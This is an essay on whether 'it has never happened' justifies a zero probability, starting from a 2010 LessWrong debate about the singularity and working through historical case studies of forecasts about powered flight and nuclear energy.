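# Forecasts that the future will resemble the past: their track record, and whether "it has never happened" justifies a probability of zero

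## The dispute over zero success rates

A status-quo forecast is a prediction that some present state will continue over a stated period, such as that nobody will build a certain machine in the next fifty years, or that a country will still have the same form of government at the end of the decade. People make such forecasts, mostly without noticing, whenever they plan a week or take out a mortgage. They also use them to answer other people's predictions. When someone predicts a transformative change, meaning a change in human life or the economy on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, a sceptic may reply that people have predicted such changes for centuries and none of the predictions came true. The zero-success-rate argument is the inference from "no prediction of this kind has ever come true" to "this one has no chance, or almost none". A believer can reply that today's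 world differs enormously from the world of 1800, so anyone in 1800 who forecast an unchanged world was wrong, and by the same reasoning the sceptic's forecast has no chance either.

### The exchange of January 2010

Both arguments appeared in a single thread on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning where many readers were interested in AI. On 8 January 2010, a user named taw published a post called "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable". It relied on prediction from the record of similar cases, a method that taw (2009) had discussed on the same site six weeks earlier in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. In the new post, taw was puzzled that so many readers believed in cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and in the singularity, here a transformation of the world by superhuman AI.

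taw grouped these beliefs by what they promise. People have offered eternal or very long life many times, and no offer has ever worked. Beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, have a "consistent 0% success rate", and so do beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings. Predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having came off slightly better, with a success rate that taw put at perhaps above zero but tiny. For the singularity, the argument runs like this:

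1. The outcomes of similar past cases predict a new case more reliably than a guess from its particulars does.
2. Belief in the singularity is one more belief in the coming of a new world.
3. People have held a great many beliefs of that kind, and every one of them has failed.
4. When every member of a large group has failed, the next member will very probably fail too.
5. So the singularity has a very low probability.

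taw left the fourth step unstated, and it carries a good deal of the weight. The 0% describes past beliefs. For the singularity itself taw asked only for a very low probability, and later in the thread explained why the two differ. The collapse of the Soviet Union was the example: the record of comparable states gave it a low chance, though not a chance of zero, and it happened. taw accepted that highly unusual events occur and doubted that anyone can reliably pick them out beforehand.

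Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and had written for years about the dangers of superhuman AI, replied by classing all of taw's scepticism as "beliefs the future will be just like the past", to which he gave a success rate of zero. He meant this at least half as parody. He then invited taw to make the next move in "Reference Class Tennis", his name for a dispute in which each side keeps proposing whichever group of past cases suits it, and said he did not believe in the game. The reply was also a little unfair to taw, who had allowed for gradual change, as another participant pointed out. But the joke contains a factual claim worth checking, that people who bet on continuity have always lost.

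A further commenter took that claim seriously and built on it. This person granted that the record looked close to zero over the whole of human history, then loosened taw's groups a little. Penicillin and vaccination lengthened life considerably. Agriculture, factories and computers changed the basic condition of humanity. Each loosened group now held a few successes. Anyone who had predicted that things would stay as they were, the commenter went on, would have been wrong, and over the last century such people had been wrong "with increasing speed". The list of inventions also suggested to the commenter that the present non-existence of a thing never justifies a 0% chance of it. Pressed for a figure, the same person thought that even 5% for the singularity fitted the record better than zero did, given that people had expected flying cars and got the internet. (One reader objected that to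 deny a particular transformation is not to predict that everything will stay the same.)

Yudkowsky (2010) returned to the subject the following month in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He objected less to taw's low number than to the use of a past record to end discussion of how AI might develop. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong essay from August 2025, still uses taw's word "unclassreferenceable", now for situations where past records stop being a guide. It argues that AI tools have put people's own careers and projects in that situation.

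### What the words mean

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate its probability. An insurer pricing a policy for a 20-year-old with a small car in a country town can group her with other 20-year-olds, owners of small cars, or drivers in country towns, and will probably get a different accident rate each time. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, writing that one event may belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in *On the Reference Class Problem*, 2014).

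taw's 0% is a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class in which the event happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, gives a simpler example, which the economist Bryan Caplan repeats with approval in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015). To judge whether a family called the Renzettis keeps a pet, Tetlock starts with the share of American households that do, 62%, and only then adjusts his estimate for the details of the family. Even here, somebody has to decide that "American households" is the right group. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting practice, makes the same point in general terms: base rates are rates of similar events, and the forecaster decides what counts as similar.

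Tetlock's two steps are called taking the outside view, which means estimating from the record of similar cases, and taking the inside view, which means estimating from the details of the case at hand. In *Forecasting with the Inside and Outside View*, a commuter who wonders whether she will get to work on time tomorrow takes the inside view by planning her morning and asking whether she can keep to the plan. She would take the outside view by counting how often she was late last month. *Inside vs. outside view* uses an example from a 1993 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, in which a team estimates how long it will need to write a school curriculum. The team can take the inside view by studying its own members and the task, or the outside view by finding out how long earlier teams took.

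The outside view is respected because of experiments on questions of about this size. Yudkowsky describes one in which researchers asked people to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. This group expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to hand in essays ten days early but handed them in one day early. When asked about similar work in the past, they recalled finishing it one day before the deadline, but they had not used that memory in their forecasts.

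Yudkowsky accepts all of that, but disputes the step from essays to the singularity. With homework, he argues, a forecaster has many past cases that are about as similar to one another as to the new one, and much the same causes are at work each time. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many. But no experiment has tested whether the millenarian sects of past centuries and a forecast about self-improving software come from the same barrel.

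People also use the terms "outside view" and "inside view" inconsistently. Caplan says that he takes the outside view "doggedly", meaning that he sides with long-run trends against the latest news. In 2009, after the Democrats' large win, he bet a fellow blogger that the Republicans would regain control of some branch of the federal government by 2017, and he won in 2010. Yet a 2002 review by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, excerpted in a mailing-list post called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, lists extrapolating trends among the habits of the *inside* view, along with studying key players' intentions and constructing scenarios. So two people who both claim the outside view can make opposite forecasts if one relies on the record that "this has never happened" and the other on the record that "this has been growing for a century".

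Credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain is three times as likely as a dry afternoon has a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.25 in a dry afternoon. People often forget the second number. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)* warns that many forecasters use "75%" to mean "pretty sure" and never ask what would have to happen for the opposite to come about. A base rate describes a set of past cases, while a credence describes one person's confidence about one case. taw's fourth step goes from a base rate of 0 to a credence near 0, and the definitions of the two terms don't guarantee that this step is sound.

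### Three questions in one

Alexander (2022), in the essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, illustrates the status-quo forecast with a security guard at a pillow shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Now and then the guard hears a noise, and it is always the wind, so he eventually stops getting up to look. His rule, "it's just the wind", is right 99.9% of the time, but following it makes him worthless as a guard, because the shop employs him for the remaining 0.1%. Alexander also describes a pundit who says of every new device that it won't change everything, and who is usually right too. Alexander worries that when many such experts agree, their agreement looks like a lot of independent evidence, although each of them may only be repeating the same rule of thumb.

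The guard is useful here because he separates three things that the LessWrong thread ran together.

One question is how often status-quo forecasts come true. Suppose that burglars break into the shop once in ten years. If the guard says every evening "no robbery tonight", he is right on about 3,650 nights and wrong on one. If he says on his first day "nobody will ever rob this shop", his single forecast fails. His opinion of the neighbourhood is nearly the same in both cases, but his success rate is above 99.9% in the first and zero in the second because the forecasts cover different periods. That is why the definition of a status-quo forecast includes a stated period, and why Yudkowsky's "zero" is hard to assess as he wrote it. A forecast that the future will be *just* like the past, in every respect and for ever, is bound to fail, but few sceptics make that forecast, and taw did not.

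Collecting examples does not help much with this, since both sides have plenty. In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker attacks the popular slogan in his title as lazy but concedes that most predicted catastrophes never arrive. He also cites promised improvements that looked smaller after careful evaluation. DARE, an American programme to keep schoolchildren off drugs, had no measurable effect on drug use, and small loans to the poor had modest effects or none. In the Guardian, Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) compares two such lists. The book, which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, lists risks that people played down, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. Shariatmadari responds with disasters that failed to arrive, from Malthus's population collapse to the Y2K computer bug, and with Yudkowsky's own prediction that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no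 later than 2010". The examples in both lists are accurate, but neither list gives a success rate, because nobody counted the cases that were left off.

How soon status-quo forecasts fail is a separate question from whether they eventually fail. Even if every long-lived shop is eventually burgled, it matters a great deal to the guard whether the burglary comes in the first week or the thirtieth year. The commenter who wrote "with increasing speed" was claiming that the lag between a status-quo forecast and the event that refuted it has shortened over the last century. That could be true even if nearly all forecasts of the form "not this year" still succeed, and it could be false even if every "never" eventually fails. The comment gave no dates, so participants in the thread could not check the claim.

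A lack of precedent does not settle how likely an event is. When a guard who has never met a burglar hears a noise at night, he still has to decide how likely a robbery is. Shariatmadari makes a similar point about forecasters, writing that a person can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial prophet of doom, "and still be right". A bad record lowers the trust one should place in the next warning, but it does not remove the danger.

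In 1900 nobody had built a perpetual motion machine or a powered aeroplane that could carry a person. One commenter in the thread pointed out that people reject perpetual motion because they have independent grounds in physics for thinking it impossible, not because of its record, whereas anyone who wondered about heavier-than-air flight could look at a bird. On this view, people should have considered the aeroplane much more likely than the perpetual motion machine well before 1903. Another commenter disagreed, though he admitted that he would not have believed the Wright brothers until they showed him an aeroplane. He argued that cranks far outnumber people like the Wrights, that a plausible argument is easy to make up for almost anything, and that someone outside the field cannot tell a sound argument from a fraudulent one.

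## Heavier-than-air flight, 1888 to 1908

People had gone up in balloons since 1783, but at the end of the nineteenth century they still disagreed about whether a machine heavier than air could fly. Such a machine stays up only while its wings move through the air. The bicycle makers Wilbur and Orville Wright flew one at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. In the preceding fifteen years, several well-informed people had forecast that nobody would do it, or not for a very long time. Most of them gave reasons, so we can check which premise failed and whether anyone could have noticed at the time.

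Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, argued in 1888 that a flying machine was physically impossible. No flying bird weighs much more than fifty pounds, and Le Conte took that as a limit that evolution had reached and could not pass. He thought muscle was a better engine, weight for weight, than anything people could build, so a machine could hardly beat the birds' limit. Yet a machine with its fuel and driver would weigh at least three hundred pounds. A few years later he withdrew the word "impossible" because of experiments by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Langley had driven flat plates through the air and found that they carried far more weight per horsepower than most people had supposed.

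### Newcomb's square-cube argument

In September 1901, Simon Newcomb, probably the most famous American astronomer of his day, published *Is the Airship Coming?* in McClure's Magazine. He declined to give a flat no, because he knew how many philosophers had called things impossible that later happened. Instead, he calculated how a flying machine's weight and wing area change with its size. If one machine is twice as long, wide and thick as another of the same design, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, because weight grows with the cube of length and area with the square. Each square foot of wing must therefore carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the smallest machines would fly best, and that a watchmaker would build the first successful one, which would "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

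Newcomb returned to the argument in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, using the example of a machine that fits in a watch case and can carry one button around the room. Doubled in size, he wrote, it might carry two or three buttons but never more than four. If the machine weighs w and the button b, its wings lift w + b. Doubling its size multiplies the lift by four and the machine's weight by eight, which leaves 4(w + b) − 8w = 4b − 4w for cargo. "Two or three" buttons is therefore right only if the machine weighs between a quarter and half as much as its button. At k times the original size, the wings lift k²(w + b) and the machine weighs k³w, so it has no lift left for cargo once k reaches 1 + b/w. A machine half as heavy as its button would reach that limit at three times its original size.

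The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that nobody can get a large aeroplane by magnifying a small one. To conclude that no aeroplane can carry a man, Newcomb needed several further assumptions, one of which he admitted. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a designer could multiply small units instead of enlarging one. In the text he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), Newcomb granted this and said that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". He then joked about lifting an excursion party with humming-birds and asked how anyone would combine their forces.

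He also assumed that a light, stiff wing needed a new material. He wanted a sheet of metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, as stiff as a board and no heavier than a ton. Aluminium is almost light enough, but a sheet that thin is too floppy. Glider builders made stiff wings without a new metal. They set one cloth-covered wing above another and joined the two with struts and diagonal wires, as in a bridge truss, so that the depth of the whole frame resisted bending.

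The most serious omission from Newcomb's argument was speed. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed, so a machine doubled in every dimension, and therefore eight times as heavy, can support its weight by flying about 41% faster. Newcomb knew the principle and explained in the 1903 article that a plate ten feet square, driven at no more than a few hundred feet a second, would bear a man. But he treated speed mainly as a danger, since the owner would have to stop somehow and would then fall "a dead mass". The Wrights' machine had about five times the area of Newcomb's plate and needed to fly at only around 45 feet a second.

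Flying faster takes more power, so the argument should have become a question about engines. By the same rough scaling, the doubled machine needs about eleven times the power of the original. Newcomb estimated that a doubled engine would give more than four times the power but less than eight, which leaves it short by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.8. Lighter engines could make up the difference, and engines had already become lighter by a much larger factor.

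A machine larger than the one Newcomb expected from a watchmaker had already flown before his first article appeared. In May 1896 Langley launched an unmanned, steam-driven model weighing about 25 pounds, which flew more than half a mile over the Potomac. *The Langley Airship*, his statement to the press about his later trials, describes the model flights as probably the first in the history of invention by bodies "far heavier than the air itself".

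### "A wonder long sought and never found"

Newcomb also had an argument that did not depend on physics. Enthusiasts kept telling him that people had once laughed at steamships too. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a poor inference when the thing in question is "a wonder long sought and never found". Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle, trisect the angle and double the cube before proving that all three are impossible by the classical methods. Newcomb thought flight might be a similar problem. In the 1906 book he stated, almost as a law, that people solve a problem at which their predecessors "have worked in vain" only if someone discovers an agency that the predecessors had never conceived of.

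This is a careful version of the zero-success-rate argument, and part of it is sound. A list of wonders leaves out the searches that failed, so it gives no success rate. Newcomb also wrote that the wisest person alive in 1801, if asked to imagine the coming century, would have given the flying machine a prominent place and left out the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. Most of the century's triumphs had not been old ambitions, so they were weak evidence that the old ambitions would succeed. A long and fruitless search is also some evidence that a thing is hard.

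Failed attempts to fly are strong evidence against flight only if they would probably have succeeded were flight possible. For most of history, would-be flyers had no engine, and their falls showed only that human arms cannot lift a human body, which hardly anyone disputed by 1901. A statistician who knew only the number of failures would have given flight a small chance in 1903 rather than none, but that number is a poor summary of the evidence when most of the attempts could not have worked.

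The comparison with geometry also supports Newcomb less than it seems to. Mathematicians gave up squaring the circle because of a proof that it was impossible, which no number of failed attempts could have replaced. Nobody had proved that heavier-than-air flight was impossible, and birds were evidence that it could be done. Newcomb replied that a bird is a complete machine, whereas an aeroplane has to carry a 150-pound pilot as dead weight. That is a fair reply, but it repeats his argument about size, so his argument from past failures depended on his calculations. His near-universal rule also has exceptions. Navigators had wanted a way to find longitude at sea for centuries, and in 1530 one scholar proposed carrying an accurate clock. John Harrison built a good enough clock in the eighteenth century, using the kind of ingenious contrivance that Newcomb thought hopeless in flight.

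Newcomb was less dogmatic about the record than his reputation suggests. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* quotes his *Independent* article as denying that the failure of flight is "a necessary conclusion from any past experience". He ended the 1901 article by forecasting, correctly, that twentieth-century progress would run "along lines that no one can anticipate" and that its results might seem more surprising than the airship. In the later essay he mentioned a newly discovered substance, evidently radium, a few specks of which held enough power to start a railway train, and wrote that only a bold prophet would set any limit to such discoveries. He expected enormous change but still ruled out heavier-than-air flight, first two years and then two months before it was achieved.

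### Chanute's record of attempts

Octave Chanute, a railway and bridge engineer, knew the history of failed attempts at flight better than Newcomb did, because he had collected them and examined what went wrong in each. The *Conclusion* of his survey *Progress in Flying Machines* (Chanute, 1894) divides flight into ten problems: the supporting power of air, the motor, the propeller, the form of the machine, the area of its wings, materials, balance, steering, taking off, and landing. He thought inventors had roughly solved several of these, mostly since 1889.

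To find how heavy a motor could be, for example, Chanute made two estimates for each way of staying up: how many pounds one horsepower would sustain in level flight, and what share of a one-man machine's total weight could go to the engine and its fuel. Multiplying the two gives the maximum weight of engine and fuel per horsepower.

| Way of staying up | Pounds sustained per horsepower | Share of weight left for the motor | Heaviest usable motor, pounds per horsepower |
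|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws | 45 | one third | 15 |
| Flapping wings | 100 | one quarter | 25 |
| Fixed wings (aeroplane) | 100 | one half | 50 |

In 1890 the lightest engines Chanute could find weighed 60 pounds per horsepower for steam, 88 for gas and 130 for electricity, all too heavy for any row of the table. By 1894 the Australian experimenter Lawrence Hargrave had a steam engine that weighed 10.7 pounds per horsepower, and Hiram Maxim, an American inventor working in England, had one that weighed 8. Both were light enough for every row, though Chanute warned that climbing takes more power than level flight. He estimated that a bird's muscles weigh about 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight, so Le Conte's premise that no engine could match muscle had failed within six years. On these figures, anyone who tried powered flight before about 1890 used an engine too heavy to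 work, and those failures are almost no evidence about whether a machine built in 1900 could fly.

The square-cube law had led Newcomb to expect that no machine would carry a man. Chanute knew the law too, but took it as a reason to build the smallest machine that could carry one man. He thought the main obstacle was balance, since nearly every practical experiment had failed for lack of it, and he advised inventors to learn control in gliders before adding a motor. He wrote that once somebody had solved balance, people might hope to fly, "perhaps at no very distant day".

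Some of this evidence was easy to find. *The Problem of Manflight*, a pamphlet by Means that sold for ten cents in Boston in 1894, included a drawing, made from a photograph, of the German engineer Otto Lilienthal gliding the year before. Lilienthal died in 1896 after losing control of a glider. In a simple tally, his death was one more failure, but he had flown many times before he lost his balance, which was the problem Chanute had singled out.

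Wilbur Wright gave much the same diagnosis in the month Newcomb's first article appeared. In a lecture to engineers in Chicago, reposted by HackerNoon as *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, he said that people already knew how to build wings that would carry an engine and a driver, and engines light enough to drive them. Maxim's 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself off the ground, then had an accident because its crew could not balance and steer it. Wright believed that once someone solved the problem of balancing and steering, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

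An informed reader in 1901 could thus have seen that the failures were changing. Earlier machines had never left the ground, while recent ones had taken off and then lost their balance. The reader could not have predicted a date from this, since the last problem can take longer to solve than all the others. But it was a good reason to think flight much more likely than the number of failures alone suggested.

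### Wilbur Wright's own forecast

The man who gave that lecture had been close to giving up a few weeks earlier. The Wrights had designed their 1901 glider from Lilienthal's tables of lift, and, according to Centennial of Flight's *What happened in 1901?*, it performed far worse than they had expected from the tables. Wilbur later said he had told Orville that year that "man would not fly for fifty years", and that he had distrusted himself and avoided all predictions ever since. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* prints the remark without a source. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Wilbur predicted that men would fly some day but not within the brothers' lifetime, while Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years". The number of years is uncertain, but the brothers' gloom is better attested. Few people alive knew more about gliders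 than Wilbur, so his pessimism counts against the view that sceptics about flight simply didn't know enough.

His lecture and his forecast do not quite contradict each other, because he could be right about which problem remained and badly wrong about how long it would take to solve. The brothers recovered by looking more closely at the failure. O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not be relied upon* quotes their biographer Fred Kelly on Orville's eventual view that if the old data were wrong, people needed more knowledge, and the disappointing glider did not show that flight was impossible. The Wrights ran their own wind-tunnel tests that autumn and winter. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Thrill of Invention* places this work in a sequence of experimental craft that began with a kite in 1899 and ended with the glider of 1902.

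That last glider worked. Ptak (2020) describes a German-language article from March 1903, nine months before the powered flights at Kitty Hawk, in which Nimführ reported some 700 flights by the brothers, the longest covering 189 metres in 26 seconds. Nimführ wrote that the machine "promptly obeyed the slightest movement of the rudder" and that longer flights would need an engine. So the balance problem was largely solved by the spring of 1903, and European readers of the journal could have known it.

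Wilbur Wright kept making predictions. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 1 January 1908, he held to his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted with some satisfaction that three other enthusiasts had predicted two years earlier that somebody in France would outdo the Wrights within three months, and nobody had. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris. Farman still had much less control in the air than the Wrights, so it is debatable whether he had solved the problem, but five years was plainly too long.

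### October to December 1903

On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-sized machine, with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, was launched from a houseboat and fell into the Potomac. Two days later the New York Times editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* argued from evolution that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in "from one million to ten million years". It reasoned that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, and that a machine would take longer because it is passive matter, whereas birds try to fly.

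The tone is facetious, and the writer probably didn't mean the figures as an estimate. They come from multiplying the bird's time by a thousand, a factor the writer didn't justify. The comparison was a worse mistake, because evolution keeps whatever happens to work and cannot investigate why a particular wing failed, as Chanute and the Wrights were doing. The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The Experimental Aircraft Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* takes its title from the gap between that flight and the lower figure.

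Scientific American drew a different lesson from the same wreck. Its 17 October article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, called it "one step in the solution" of the problem and printed Langley's own explanation. Langley believed that a clutch on the launching track had failed to let go and pulled the machine down at launch, and that the engine had worked perfectly and was undamaged. Newcomb's second article appeared on 22 October. Langley tried again on 8 December and failed again. Two days later, a Times editorial, reprinted in part in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), advised him to stop wasting his time because "there are more useful employments" for men of his type.

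The advice was not obviously bad for Langley, who never got his full-sized machine to fly, but it was poor evidence about anyone else. Both the Times and Newcomb wrote as though the most eminent and best-funded inventor represented the whole field. A week later the Wright brothers, who had much less money, flew four times in one day.

### What people believed afterwards

The event did not convince most people. *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, by Kelly, describes the brothers' flights in 1904 and 1905 over a cow pasture outside Dayton, beside a road, a railway and an electric tram line. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes. Tram passengers visited a local newspaper to ask why it printed nothing about the flights, and its city editor later explained, "We just didn't believe it." Before Kitty Hawk, one neighbour had said that people would fly when they discovered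 perpetual motion, treating as alike the two cases that the LessWrong commenter of 2010 wanted to distinguish. Kelly puts much of the blame for the disbelief on articles like Newcomb's, which he thinks editors read but few ordinary people did. He doesn't show that the Dayton editors had read them, though the general opinion quite likely reached them somehow.

The chapter in Newcomb's 1906 book, which appeared after the 24-mile flight, still includes his statement that he considered it demonstrated, as completely as any physical fact could be, that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would make "a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances". *The Limits of Flight* (1908), an account in the Dominion, a New Zealand newspaper, of his article in the *Nineteenth Century*, reports that by September 1908 he accepted flight as a fact but denied that it would ever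 do much useful work. He argued that an aeroplane could carry more only with larger wings, which would make it weak and unmanageable, and that it could not stop in the air for repairs. An airship able to compete with ocean steamers, he said, would have to be half a mile long. He thought aircraft would have no military value except for reconnaissance, and he called the exceptional cases in which an airship might serve some purpose "few and unimportant".

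Chanute, who had been right about nearly everything else, shared Newcomb's pessimism about commercial flight. Like Newcomb, he relied on the square-cube law, and he predicted that flying machines would seldom carry more than ten passengers and would never compete for heavy freight. Neither man allowed enough for speed. Chanute's example of a colossal aeroplane was Maxim's, which had 5,500 square feet of wing and which Maxim hoped would lift seven tons. The first Boeing 747s had about the same wing area but took off at over 300 tons, mainly because they moved so much faster. Newcomb's revised forecast took longer to fail than his original one, but it failed partly because of the same omission.

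After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* returned to Newcomb's "demonstration" and set his words beside the achievement. Most people now attribute a different sentence to him, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but Today in Science History notes that, like some other famous bad predictions, the quotation always appears without a source. His genuine statement is more careful, because it covers only known substances, machinery and forces. But the Wrights flew with spruce, muslin, steel wire and a petrol engine, all of which Newcomb knew about.

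## Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, reviewed 25 years of work on the atomic nucleus at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester. Newspapers reported that he had dismissed atomic power. A little over nine years later, physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. Unlike Newcomb, who was wrong about what people could build from materials he already knew, Rutherford was right about every process he knew. Physicists did not discover fission, the process that made nuclear power possible, until five years after he spoke.

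### The proton experiments

*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints the passage from The Times of 12 September. Rutherford said that one transformed atom might release far more energy than the proton that struck it supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He said that people who hoped to find a source of power in transforming atoms were "talking moonshine".

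"This way" referred to an experiment at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used a high voltage to fire protons, the positively charged nuclei of hydrogen, at the light metal lithium. A lithium nucleus that absorbed a proton split into two helium nuclei and released about 17 million electron volts of energy. An electron volt is the energy a proton gains from one volt. By 1933 their apparatus could give each proton 700,000 electron volts, so each split released about 24 times the energy given to the proton that caused it.

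But nearly every proton missed. According to Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, Rutherford later put the success rate at one in a hundred million. At 700,000 electron volts each, a hundred million protons carry 70 million million electron volts, and the one hit releases 17 million. On these rough figures, the experimenter uses about four million times as much energy as he gets back. Rutherford's judgement of this method still stands. Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", but better aim would not have solved it, because protons lose most of their energy to the electrons in the target.

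### How a chain reaction avoids the cost

With protons, the experimenter has to accelerate every projectile. If each reaction instead released particles that set off more reactions of the same kind, he would have to accelerate only the first. Let k be the average number of new reactions that each reaction triggers. If k is below 1, one initial reaction leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) reactions, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 the process continues as long as the fuel lasts, and above 1 it grows. With k = 2, the eightieth generation alone contains about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

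Protons and lithium cannot sustain a chain reaction, because the reaction uses up a proton and releases none. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, was a better candidate. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it, and even a slow neutron can enter. If some nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, the process could sustain itself, provided that on average at least one of the two caused another reaction instead of escaping or being absorbed by impurities. According to Europhysics News (2011), the moonshine remark is true of a single reaction, and only a chain reaction changes the situation.

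The neutron even came up at Leicester. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), Nature's report of the discussion, forecast that the neutron would prove "a very powerful weapon of research", and later in the same paragraph called hopes of power "the merest moonshine".

### "No known process does this" and "nothing will do this"

Different accounts of the speech contain different forecasts. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford ruled out atomic power only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In A. S. Eve's 1939 biography, he added that "we are not likely ever to be able to do so". The Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a cable, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded" and reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

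"No known process does this" describes the state of knowledge. Hardly anyone was better placed than Rutherford to say it, and it remained true until December 1938. "Nothing will do this" also covers processes that nobody has discovered yet, and an expert's command of the known ones is much weaker evidence about those. Sometimes a law of nature closes the gap, as the conservation of energy does for perpetual motion. No law did so here. Physicists had known for thirty years that radium gives out enormous amounts of energy, and by the 1920s they could calculate how much energy a nuclear reaction would release from the mass that disappeared. They lacked only a method, which is a poor reason for a probability of zero. (Even in Eve's version, "not likely ever" stops short of zero.)

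Rutherford had also argued from the record. He once told the chemist Arthur Smithells not to worry about atoms disintegrating, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939 Otto Frisch, one of the physicists who first explained fission, similarly inferred that a chain reaction in uranium must be impossible because uranium deposits still existed. The survival of the deposits is good evidence that ore left in the ground does not explode, but poor evidence about refined uranium set in very pure graphite, an arrangement that does not occur in the ground. Slow chain reactions did run in uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon about two billion years ago, and French scientists found the traces in 1972.

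The historian John Jenkin doubts that Rutherford's public statements show what he believed. In a 2011 article that *Advent calendar #23* quotes, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and followed "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" the prospect of a terrible weapon. Some evidence is consistent with this view. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release this energy until people had learned to live in peace. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes this fear. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might some day matter to the country's defence.

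Other evidence fits badly with Jenkin's view that Rutherford was hiding the prospect of nuclear energy. Rutherford was also dismissive in private, to Smithells and to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who brought him a scheme for a chain reaction using protons and helium nuclei. Szilard's visit exasperated him so much that he complained to the first person he met in the corridor. In January 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy. He is unlikely to have pointed out this missing step if he was trying to hide the prospect. Badash and colleagues think that irritation at wild speculation probably prompted the moonshine remark, which seems the simpler explanation. If Jenkin is right, though, the remark was not a sincere forecast, and it shows little about how well experts judge the prospects of new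 technology.

### Szilard's search for an element

Szilard had left Berlin a few days after the Reichstag fire and was living in London without a post. The year before, he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956, and had taken it as fiction. In his recollections, *England 1933*, he says that a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech set him thinking as he walked around London. He stopped for a red light on Southampton Row, and as he crossed, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction if someone assembled a large enough mass of it. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates the idea to 12 September, but Szilard remembered only that it was August, September or October.

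Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. He first considered beryllium, because published figures showed that it weighed more than the pieces it might split into, so splitting it should release energy. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium turned out to be stable. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of a chain reaction, and he assigned it to the Admiralty to keep it secret. The patent named no fuel that would have worked, and some of its reactions required clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed.

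Szilard then wanted to test all 92 elements. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have "no luck with such fantastic ideas in England", and the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the necessary £2,000 but could not. Their caution is understandable, because Szilard had little evidence to show them.

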